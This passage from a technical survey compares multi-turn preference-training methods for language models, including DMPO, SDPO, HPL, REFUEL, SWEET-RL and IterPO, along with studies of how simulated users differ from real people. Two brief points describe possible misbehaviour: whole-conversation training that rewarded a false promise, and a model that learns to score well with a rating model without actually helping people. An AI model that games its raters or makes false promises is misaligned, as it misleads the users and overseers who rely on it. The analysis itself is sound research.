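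DMPO loss = −log σ( β Σ φ(t, T⁺) log(π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) / π₀(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)) − β Σ φ(t, T⁻) log(π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) / π₀(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)) )

φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

T is the number of actions in a trajectory, t counts from zero, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives later turns less weight:

| Action | Naive loss | DMPO, γ = 0.99 | DMPO, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of five | 1 | 1 | 1 |
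| Second | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Third | 1 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Total for 5 actions | 5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Total for 15 actions | 15 | 7.8 | 2.0 |

How much DMPO corrects for length depends on γ. At γ = 0.5, a 15-action trajectory has hardly more total weight than a 5-action one, but at γ = 0.99 it has 2.6 times as much.

This fits the experiments, in which Shi and colleagues first used failed attempts as rejected trajectories even though these often contained repeated actions or meaningless text. With this noisy data, a small γ worked best. DPO's performance also dropped quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held up. Once the researchers removed the noisy trajectories, a larger γ worked better, presumably because the model could now learn something from the later turns.

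DMPO's overall gains were modest. With noisy data, it beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two models, by at most 2.5 points out of 100, and lost one by 4.1. With clean data, it scored 72.4 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, against 68.5 for the researchers' own run of ETO, and the two methods were within a point of each other on WebShop and on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. Song and colleagues had reported 73.8 for ETO on the familiar tasks with the same base model, so the two groups' ETO scores differed by 5.3 points, more than the 3.9 points between DMPO and ETO in the researchers' own runs.

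DMPO is still used for tasks that a program can check. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies it to agents that work in a computer terminal. The paper uses automatic verifiers to score several trajectories in the same environment, then pairs a higher-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one.

### Mathematics with a code interpreter

The naive loss is exact when the environment's replies are predictable, as they are with the code interpreter that Xiong and colleagues used. Their models had up to six rounds to solve each mathematical problem. Their multi-turn DPO is the naive loss, so it leaves out the interpreter's output.

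The preference pairs came from the model's own solutions. For each problem, the current model wrote 20 solutions and an earlier version wrote 10 more to add variety. A program checked the final answers, and the team paired one correct solution with one incorrect solution, both picked at random. The model sometimes gave a memorised correct answer even though its code had just failed, so the team removed those solutions. Each of three rounds produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs.

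The researchers also adapted Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs no pairs. Each solution has only a label, correct or incorrect. Let R be the sum of its implicit rewards and z a baseline that reflects how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average. With equal weights for both labels, the loss is:

- 1 − σ(R − z) for a correct solution
- 1 − σ(z − R) for an incorrect one

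If R is 1 and z is 0.2, the loss is 0.31 for a correct solution and 0.69 for an incorrect one. Because KTO computes a loss for each solution separately, it can use problems that the model always or never solves, which provide no pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Gemma 1.1 7B, a small model from 2024. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

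| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| The same, plus the model's own correct solutions | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| DPO that also trains on the interpreter's output | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-turn DPO with the original reference model throughout | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Multi-turn KTO | 82.1 | 49.5 |

Leaving the interpreter's output out of the loss raised the scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points on both tests for all four models the team trained. This is good evidence for leaving it out, which requires nothing extra. When faulty code produces a long error message, much of a loss that includes the message comes from text the model will never have to write.

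Replacing the reference model after each round mattered even more for this model. Unlike ETO, multi-turn DPO was still improving in its third round. One likely reason is that each round used a new set of problems, with new preferred and rejected solutions.

### Finding the turn where a conversation went wrong

In the laptop example from the previous section, whole-conversation training promoted a false promise because it came at the end of a successful chat. In *SDPO* (segment-level direct preference optimisation), Kong, Ma and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training only on a short stretch of conversation around a mistake.

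The experiments used SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. GPT-4o rates how well a character achieved its goal from 0 to 10, and how the conversation affected the characters' relationship from −5 to 5. The model was first trained on conversations generated by GPT-4 Turbo. It then talked to itself and to GPT-4o in new scenarios, and any conversation with a goal score below 7 could be used as the rejected example in a preference pair.

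In one example, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping, and Amara wants to stay in the city. Isabelle suggests a nearby campsite, then gives in and agrees to a hotel beside a park, which earns her a goal score of 2. The method turns this into a training pair in four steps:

1. **Find the faulty turn.** GPT-4o looks for a message that was important to the goal and could have been better. It picks turn 3, Isabelle's first reply after Amara objects.
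2. **Sample better continuations.** The model continues the conversation from that point five times. In the best version, Isabelle accepts the park but proposes a single, easy night of camping later, and her score rises to 6. If no continuation beats the original, the conversation is discarded.
3. **Choose the segment.** GPT-4o marks the part of the new conversation that made the difference, here turns 3 to 5. The same number of turns from the original becomes the rejected segment.
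4. **Train on the segment.** The loss is the naive trajectory loss, summed only over Isabelle's messages within the two segments.

This produced 1,019 pairs, and 89% of the segments were three turns long, usually with two messages from the trained model and one from its partner.

The table compares SDPO with three alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO trained on only the first message that differed. ETO and DMPO used the same rejected conversations but paired them with the best of five new conversations started from the beginning. The last column averages goal and relationship scores with three partners on the hardest scenarios.

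| Training | Goal, talking to itself | Relationship, talking to itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 3.86 |
| DPO on one message | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 4.23 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 4.20 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 4.11 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 4.44 |

SDPO came first in every column, and also led with a Mistral model. The quality of the preferred conversations cannot explain SDPO's lead, because ETO and DMPO used new conversations that scored higher than SDPO's continuations. On the hard scenarios, whole-conversation training did no better than training on a single message. These figures all come from one test run per model, so the smaller differences may be noise.

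The researchers also tracked how much more probable the preferred segment became relative to the rejected one during training, to see why one message might not be enough. With DPO on the first message, nearly all of the change came from that message. With SDPO, the gap between the segments grew much faster.

This shows that learning a better reply at turn 3 does not by itself teach the model the better reply at turn 5. The faster growth under SDPO is less informative, since SDPO trains directly on the later messages. The measurement also uses stored messages, so a model trained only on turn 3 could still write a good turn 5 of its own. The benchmark scores are better evidence of whether it does.

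### Segments of unequal length

SDPO gives the preferred and rejected segments equal lengths so that the normalising constants cancel. Kong and colleagues tested what happens otherwise:

| Turns in the rejected segment | Turns in the preferred segment | Goal, talking to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | The same number | 8.56 |
| All that remain | All that remain | 8.19 |
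| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |

The SDPO paper presents its poor results with unequal lengths as support for its theory. However, the theory has a gap. It starts from the same visiting frequencies as DMPO, which should give earlier turns more weight, but the SDPO loss weights all turns equally.

The derivation with V and Q from the previous section fits the loss better. The ideal implicit rewards in a segment sum to the value of the conversation just after the segment's last message, minus its value at the start of the segment and any changes in value due to chance in the partner's replies. Both segments start from the same history, so the starting value cancels even if their lengths differ. On this view, the loss is right if the preferred segment leaves the conversation in a more promising position.

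Likelihood displacement may explain the collapses better, since both happened when the rejected segment was longer. When the preferred segment was longer, training stayed stable but achieved less. Developers who train on whole conversations may therefore want to check whether the rejected ones are systematically longer.

### Several levels at once

Comparing whole trajectories leaves credit assignment unsolved, while the value of a single action is hard to estimate. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, combine three units in a method called hierarchical preference learning (HPL). Its loss adds four terms:

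- an imitation loss on expert trajectories;
- a DPO loss that compares the expert's whole trajectory with a failed attempt, as in ETO;
- a DPO loss that compares everything the expert did from some point on with what the agent did from there;
- a DPO loss that compares a short group of expert actions with an equally long group from the agent, given the same history.

A group of actions should correspond to a small sub-task, such as fetching an apple from the fridge. To estimate how good a group is, the agent finishes the task five times from where the group ends, and the method averages the final scores. Training starts with short groups in which the expert's actions are clearly better, and later adds longer groups and closer comparisons.

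The researchers tried four ways to divide a trajectory into groups and tested two Qwen2.5 models on WebShop, ALFWorld and a database task. Scores are averages over three seeds. IPR, an earlier method, compares continuations from single steps.

| Training | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model | Unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.0 | 60.9 | 73.6 |
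| ETO | 55.4 | 63.5 | 77.9 |
| IPR | 55.5 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| HPL, three equal groups | 58.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 56.7 | 66.3 | 78.6 |
| HPL, cut where the agent is uncertain | 57.0 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| HPL, cut by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 | 84.1 |

IPR and ETO perform almost equally well. Estimating step values from several completed attempts evidently avoids the collapse that Song and colleagues saw with single actions, but it adds little improvement. Comparing groups does help, and removing the group term from HPL hurt performance more than removing either of the other DPO terms. Most of HPL's gain came from ALFWorld. On WebShop and the database task, its best version beat ETO by only one or two points with the 7B model.

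The order of training also matters. In a separate comparison, the 7B model scored 67.8 with the staged schedule and 65.3 when it was trained on all the groups from the start.

Gao and colleagues also prove that groups of a suitable length reduce the variance of the loss but add a small bias. The proof is of little help for these tasks because it relies on later rewards being discounted, and the researchers say that the discount factor here is close to 1. With a factor of 0.99, β = 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, their formula gives a group length of more than 500 actions, far longer than any of the tasks.

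### Emotional support and customer service

Two projects from 2026 compare strategies instead of wording. They address the same credit problem in conversation, but both move away from DPO.

In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose among eight support strategies at each turn. One language model plays the person seeking support, another writes the supporter's replies, and a third rates them. The system explores many branches of a conversation and estimates how well each strategy works over the next few turns.

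Pairs enter through a ranking loss. If the search found strategy a⁺ better than a⁻ in state s, an evaluation model V learns to score it higher by at least a margin m:

ranking loss = max( 0, m − (V(s, a⁺) − V(s, a⁻)) )

A second loss makes the strategy probabilities along each path agree with the estimated values at its start and end. In the ideal solution, a strategy's probability is proportional to the total reward of all the endings it can lead to. If two strategies lead to totals of 3 and 1, the model should choose the first one 75% of the time. This favours strategies with many possible endings, since three mediocre endings can outweigh one good one. The practical version reduces this problem by using average ratings from the search.

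Human experts preferred the trained 7B model's replies to GPT-4o's in 48.5% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4o's in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties. On one dataset, the model scored a macro-F1 of 63.6 for choosing the same strategy as the human supporter, but only 55.1 when trained without the second loss. The method also separated good strategies from bad ones more clearly than DPO combined with the same kind of search, though this comparison doesn't show how much better the resulting conversations are.

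*Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* has an even looser connection to DPO, despite its name. One model picks a sequence of skills for the next reply and another writes the reply. Both learn by reinforcement learning. The first is rewarded for how closely its skills match a teacher model's list, and the second for how highly GPT-4 grades its replies. On shopping dialogues, a 7B model scored 0.924 on the researchers' own measure of task success, against 0.858 with PPO. On a public benchmark, the scores were 0.754 and 0.750. The paper did not include DPO as a baseline.

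### Who decides which part was better?

The methods differ most in where their labels come from:

| Method | What it compares | Source of the better side | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO and DMPO | Whole trajectories | Mostly experts | The environment's score |
| Multi-turn DPO | Whole solutions | The model's own correct solutions | A check of the final answer |
| HPL | Trajectories, continuations and groups | Experts | The environment's score, and trust in the expert |
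| SDPO | A few turns | The model's best continuation out of five | GPT-4o |
| Emotional-support model | Strategies at one turn | A search through simulated conversations | A language model's ratings |

Expert data make labelling easy, but the agent may just learn the expert's style, a risk that Curci and colleagues described for pairs in which one model always wins. Kong and colleagues saw a related problem. Preferred continuations from GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than those from the model being trained, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 for continuations in which the model talked to itself.

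HPL does not depend much on a strong judge. It uses GPT-4o only to mark where one sub-task ends and the next begins, and splitting where the agent is uncertain instead lowered the 7B model's score by just 0.4 points.

SDPO depends much more on a judge model, GPT-4o, which finds the faulty turn, scores the continuations, chooses the segment and grades the final test. Three of the researchers checked 40 of its decisions. On average, they judged 68% of its choices of faulty turn correct, 27% debatable and 5% wrong. The figures for its choices of segment were similar. "Debatable" usually meant that a choice was reasonable but might not be the best.

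GPT-4o seems least necessary for choosing the segment, because a fixed length of three turns already achieved most of the gain. Letting GPT-4o choose raised the score from 8.40 to 8.56, although nearly nine in ten of its segments were also three turns long. Finding the faulty turn may matter more, but the reported experiments vary the segment's length and not how its start is found, so they don't show how well SDPO would work with a weaker judge or a randomly chosen turn.

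### From checkable tasks to conversations with people

Results from agent tasks only partly carry over to open conversation. Leaving out the other party's text should help everywhere, since the reason for it does not depend on the task. Comparing segments that share a history probably helps everywhere too, because it removes differences in how the conversations began.

The labels are harder to transfer. A program can check whether a maths answer is correct or whether an agent bought the right shoes, but it cannot check whether a person felt understood, so a model has to rate that instead. A model trained on those ratings may learn to score well without making people feel understood, and testing it with the same rating model would not reveal this.

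People are also less predictable than a code interpreter, so luck affects which conversations seem better. SDPO's way of choosing pairs can make this worse. Suppose the model's messages are equally good in all five continuations, and the scores differ only because of the partner's replies, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the five will still score about 1.2 points above average. The original conversation entered the dataset because its score was low, which may also have been bad luck. Training on some pairs will therefore reward messages that were no better than the ones they replaced.

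SDPO's gains also depended on the model's conversation partner. The goal score rose by 0.75 when the model talked to itself and by 0.60 when it talked to GPT-4o, the two partners it had trained with. It rose by 0.35 with GPT-4o mini, which it had not trained with. Training with both partners worked better than training with either alone, so a wider range of partners might help further. But human users differ from these models more than the models differ from one another, and the SOTOPIA tests did not include conversations with people.

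## Does it help to run new conversations or train a critic?

Some methods do more than adapt the DPO loss. They have the model hold new conversations during training, or they train a critic, a second model that estimates how much each message helps the outcome. These methods usually beat training on stored pairs in published tests, but most of those tests use a language model in place of the user. An experiment with real people shows that this substitution can be misleading.

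### Comparing two new conversations

Besides the RLHF runs described earlier, Lang and colleagues tested their main method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). It drops the reward model and with it the Bradley-Terry assumption. Each training step has four parts:

1. The current policy holds two conversations with a simulated user on the same topic.
2. A preference model, which learned from labelled pairs of conversations, estimates the probability that one is better than the other.
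3. A value model estimates at each turn how likely the finished conversation is to win.
4. Training makes a message more probable if the conversation went better after it than the value model had predicted.

The value model divides credit for the verdict on a conversation among its turns. If a simulated student suddenly becomes enthusiastic by chance, its estimate rises at the next turn, so later messages get no credit for that luck. The message just before the change may get too much credit, but this averages out over many conversations.

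The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after allowing for the KL penalty. Lang and colleagues prove that an exact version of MTPO converges to it. At that point:

π\*(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Here α is the strength of the KL penalty. Q is the chance that a conversation containing message a beats another conversation generated by the same policy, minus the penalty for the remaining turns. Suppose α = 0.1, and one message leads to a win 60% of the time and another 40%. Ignoring the penalty for later turns, the ratio of the first message's probability to the second's grows by a factor of e², or about 7. As with IPO, the change stays finite even when one message always wins.

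The version of MTPO that did best in the simulated lessons samples from a mixture of the policy and the reference model. It won 71% of comparisons against RLHF on whole conversations with a 770-million-parameter model and 86% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Lang and colleagues suspect it did better because its conversations vary more, which makes comparing them more informative.

They also trained a simulated car dealer whose true reward was the sale price. Using only preferences, MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for RLHF and 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the price itself. However, the models were small and DPO was not among the baselines. In the lessons, the same language model labelled the training data and judged the final comparisons.

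### Two continuations from one turn

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid the value model. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The policy talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The method returns to a randomly chosen turn, where the policy writes a second message, and the conversation continues from there to the end.
3. A reward model scores both finished conversations, giving R and R′.
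4. Training fits the policy to the difference between the scores.

The loss for two messages a and a′ that follow the same history s is:

REFUEL loss = ( h/η − (R − R′) )², where h = log(π(a|s) / πₜ(a|s)) − log(π(a′|s) / πₜ(a′|s))

πₜ is the policy that held the conversations, and η controls how far one round of training can move it.

The squared error also averages out luck, because its minimum lies at the mean of the targets. In the earlier example of a seller's two prices, the target R − R′ is +5 if the buyer accepts the high price, which happens a quarter of the time, and −1 otherwise, so its mean is +0.5. At η = 1, a policy that started with even odds learns to ask for the high price the ideal 62% of the time, compared with 45% under the naive trajectory loss. However, REFUEL needs a numerical score for every conversation, so a preference label alone is not enough.

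Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for two rounds, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's on 500 test conversations:

| Training | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last turn, stored conversations | 51.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO on the last turn, stored histories with new answers | 56.2% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
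| DPO on the last turn of new conversations | 56.8% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO on any turn, stored histories with new continuations | 57.4% | 49.2% | 52.7% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training on stored histories causes problems late in a conversation. By turn 5, the model is continuing from its own earlier messages, which differ from those in the training data. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift.

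Most of the improvement over training on stored conversations came from new data rather than a new loss. Training DPO on new answers and new histories raised its average win rate by about 8 points, and REFUEL added another 3. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so REFUEL's lead is clearer at turn 5 than on average. The 8B model trained with REFUEL scored 3 to 4 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model had the higher average, at 61.2%.

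In a second test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and did not depend on the model's answers. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on the Anthropic dialogues, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative. On the other dataset, it won 79.6%, compared with 73.4% for the best alternative. This test did not include DPO.

### A critic that has the answer

A critic can judge a message better if it has information that the policy lacks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on collaborative programming. The user gives a vague description of a function, and the agent can ask questions for up to ten rounds before it submits its code. A language model plays the user and answers from a reference solution. The agent succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests.

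Training has two stages. In the first, the critic learns from pairs of stored conversations, each with a better and a worse outcome. It gives each message this score:

score = average over the message's tokens of log( critic's probability / frozen copy's probability )

The critic is itself trained with trajectory-level DPO, adjusted for length, which raises the total score of the better conversation relative to the worse one. But its input includes the reference code. If that code rounds prices to two decimals and the description doesn't mention rounding, the critic can learn to give a question about rounding a high score.

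In the second stage, the policy generates 16 candidate messages for a turn. The critic ranks them, and ordinary DPO trains the policy to prefer one message from the top half over one from the bottom half. This stage needs no replies from a user.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, including a second task in which the agent designs web pages.

| Training | Programming tasks solved | Web pages, win rate against GPT-4o |
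|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% | Not reported |
| SWEET-RL without the length adjustment | 3.6% | Not reported |

DPO on whole conversations achieved two thirds of SWEET-RL's gain on the programming task. Without the reference code, using the critic gave a worse result than using no critic, so the extra information matters more than the critic. Without the length adjustment, the policy's messages kept getting shorter.

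The critic also needs enough data. SWEET-RL did worse than DPO with only 3,000 of the 15,000 programming conversations. A conversation with someone who is upset also has no reference solution, unlike many programming tasks.

### Learning from logged conversations

Iterative policy optimisation (IterPO) uses a critic but needs neither a reference solution nor a simulated user during training. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, designed it for companies that deploy a model, collect conversations for some days or weeks, and then retrain it:

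1. Deploy the current policy and record each conversation with its outcome.
2. Train a critic to predict the eventual reward from the conversation so far and the model's next message.
3. Take recorded conversations up to some turn, have the policy write several possible next messages, and score them with the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then makes the messages that score above the group's average more probable.
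4. Deploy the new policy and repeat.

The critic's score stands in for the rest of the conversation, so step 3 can treat each turn as a single response. A classic reinforcement learning theorem justifies this. Suppose that, at every point in a conversation, the new policy's messages have at least as high an expected final reward as the old policy's, assuming the old policy writes all later messages. Then the new policy is at least as good over whole conversations.

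The theorem assumes an exact critic. A learned critic is reliable only for messages like those in the logs, and it learns little from a policy that nearly always writes the same thing. Long or very unpredictable conversations also make the reward harder to predict.

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games in which Qwen2.5 7B played both sides. They ran four rounds of 400 conversations each. Rewards shrink by 10% per turn, so a deal worth 0.8 counts as 0.65 if it comes two turns later. The table shows average discounted rewards on new scenarios. Here, KTO learned from whether each conversation ended in agreement.

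| Game | Before training | GRPO on each turn's immediate reward | Multi-turn KTO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling used goods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

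IterPO reached agreements sooner and got better terms. In two of the games, it learned to concede minor issues in exchange for major ones. Looking ahead made almost no difference when selling used goods, and KTO was clearly better at dividing camping supplies. The comparison did not include DPO. The other negotiator was the same model throughout, so the policy could adapt to its habits.

### What the methods need

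| Method | New conversations | Feedback | Additional models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO | Throughout training | Comparisons of whole conversations | Preference model and value model |
| REFUEL | In every round | A score for each conversation | None, if a suitable reward model exists |
| SWEET-RL | None, only new messages | Outcomes and a reference solution | Critic |
| IterPO | Between rounds | An outcome for each conversation | Critic |

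MTPO and REFUEL require tens of thousands of user replies to a half-trained model, so in practice the user is simulated. IterPO can learn from real users, but they encounter each version's mistakes until the next round.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

The usual simulated user is a language model told to play a customer or a student. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an agent. They compared these people with 31 simulators on writing style, reactions to mistakes, the agent's success rate and ratings of the agent. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely users matched, separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

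The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all the details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulators also rated the agent too highly.

Better prompts may not make simulated users behave like real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated search user averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Changing the prompt altered averages like these, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

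### What happens to the gains with real people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on training directly. They used reinforcement learning to train the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else fixed. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

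With the role-playing simulator, training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same simulator played the user. Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
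| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

The 20-point gain in simulation brought no measurable benefit to people. Testing with a different simulator would have revealed part of the problem. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with role-play scored 72.9 and the other assistant scored 82.5. Testing with a simulator not used in training is therefore an easy precaution.

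A larger fine-tuned simulator helped significantly, but a larger role-playing model did not. Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and a range of personalities closed part of the gap on a benchmark of real requests. On mathematics and programming requests, using the fine-tuned simulator instead of the basic role-playing one made no significant difference, presumably because success there depends less on the user's behaviour.

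However, fine-tuning on real messages does not always produce a good simulator. One such simulator scored only 62.0 in the customer-service comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, below many ordinary models. Its training data came from general chats, so it may have been poorly suited to simulating customers with a fixed task. The index also measures how closely a simulator resembles people, which may differ from how useful it is for training.

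In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) used DPO to make a user simulator more realistic. They first fine-tuned a model on real users' messages to a mental health chatbot. They then trained a classifier to tell simulated conversations from real ones and used it to pick out the least convincing messages. The simulator generated eight alternatives to each, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the most convincing one. After two rounds, the correlation between simulated and real failure rates across 14 chatbots had risen from 0.53 to 0.82. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few chatbots. The researchers have not yet used the simulator to train a chatbot.

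Training with more difficult users does not necessarily help either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid each sentence of a simulated user's replies from the agent with a probability of 40%. This lowered the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with clear replies from 53.9% to 41.2% on customer-service tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on bookings. Training with the incomplete replies gave success rates of 39.2% and 74.8% under the same conditions, which was no real improvement.

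Bao and colleagues improved credit assignment by having the agent note what the task requires and what is still missing, then comparing turns with matching notes from different attempts during training. For a 2-billion-parameter agent, this raised success on bookings with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, much as the naive trajectory loss does.

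### When stored pairs are the sensible choice

Stored pairs are a good choice when the other party's replies are predictable, as with a code interpreter. They also suit small projects, because SWEET-RL needed more than 3,000 conversations to overtake DPO, and a company with a few hundred is unlikely to train a reliable critic.

Another advantage of records of conversations with real people is that the users' replies are genuine. Replacing these records with conversations between the model and an overly cooperative simulator could make the training data worse. If the records contain outcomes but no natural pairs, IterPO or KTO can use them without a simulator.

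New conversations are most likely to help when conversations are long and the trained model's messages have moved away from those in the records. A team can then start by collecting new conversations and keeping the DPO loss, a combination that achieved most of the improvement in the REFUEL experiment. A critic is more likely to be worth adding if it can use information that the policy lacks.
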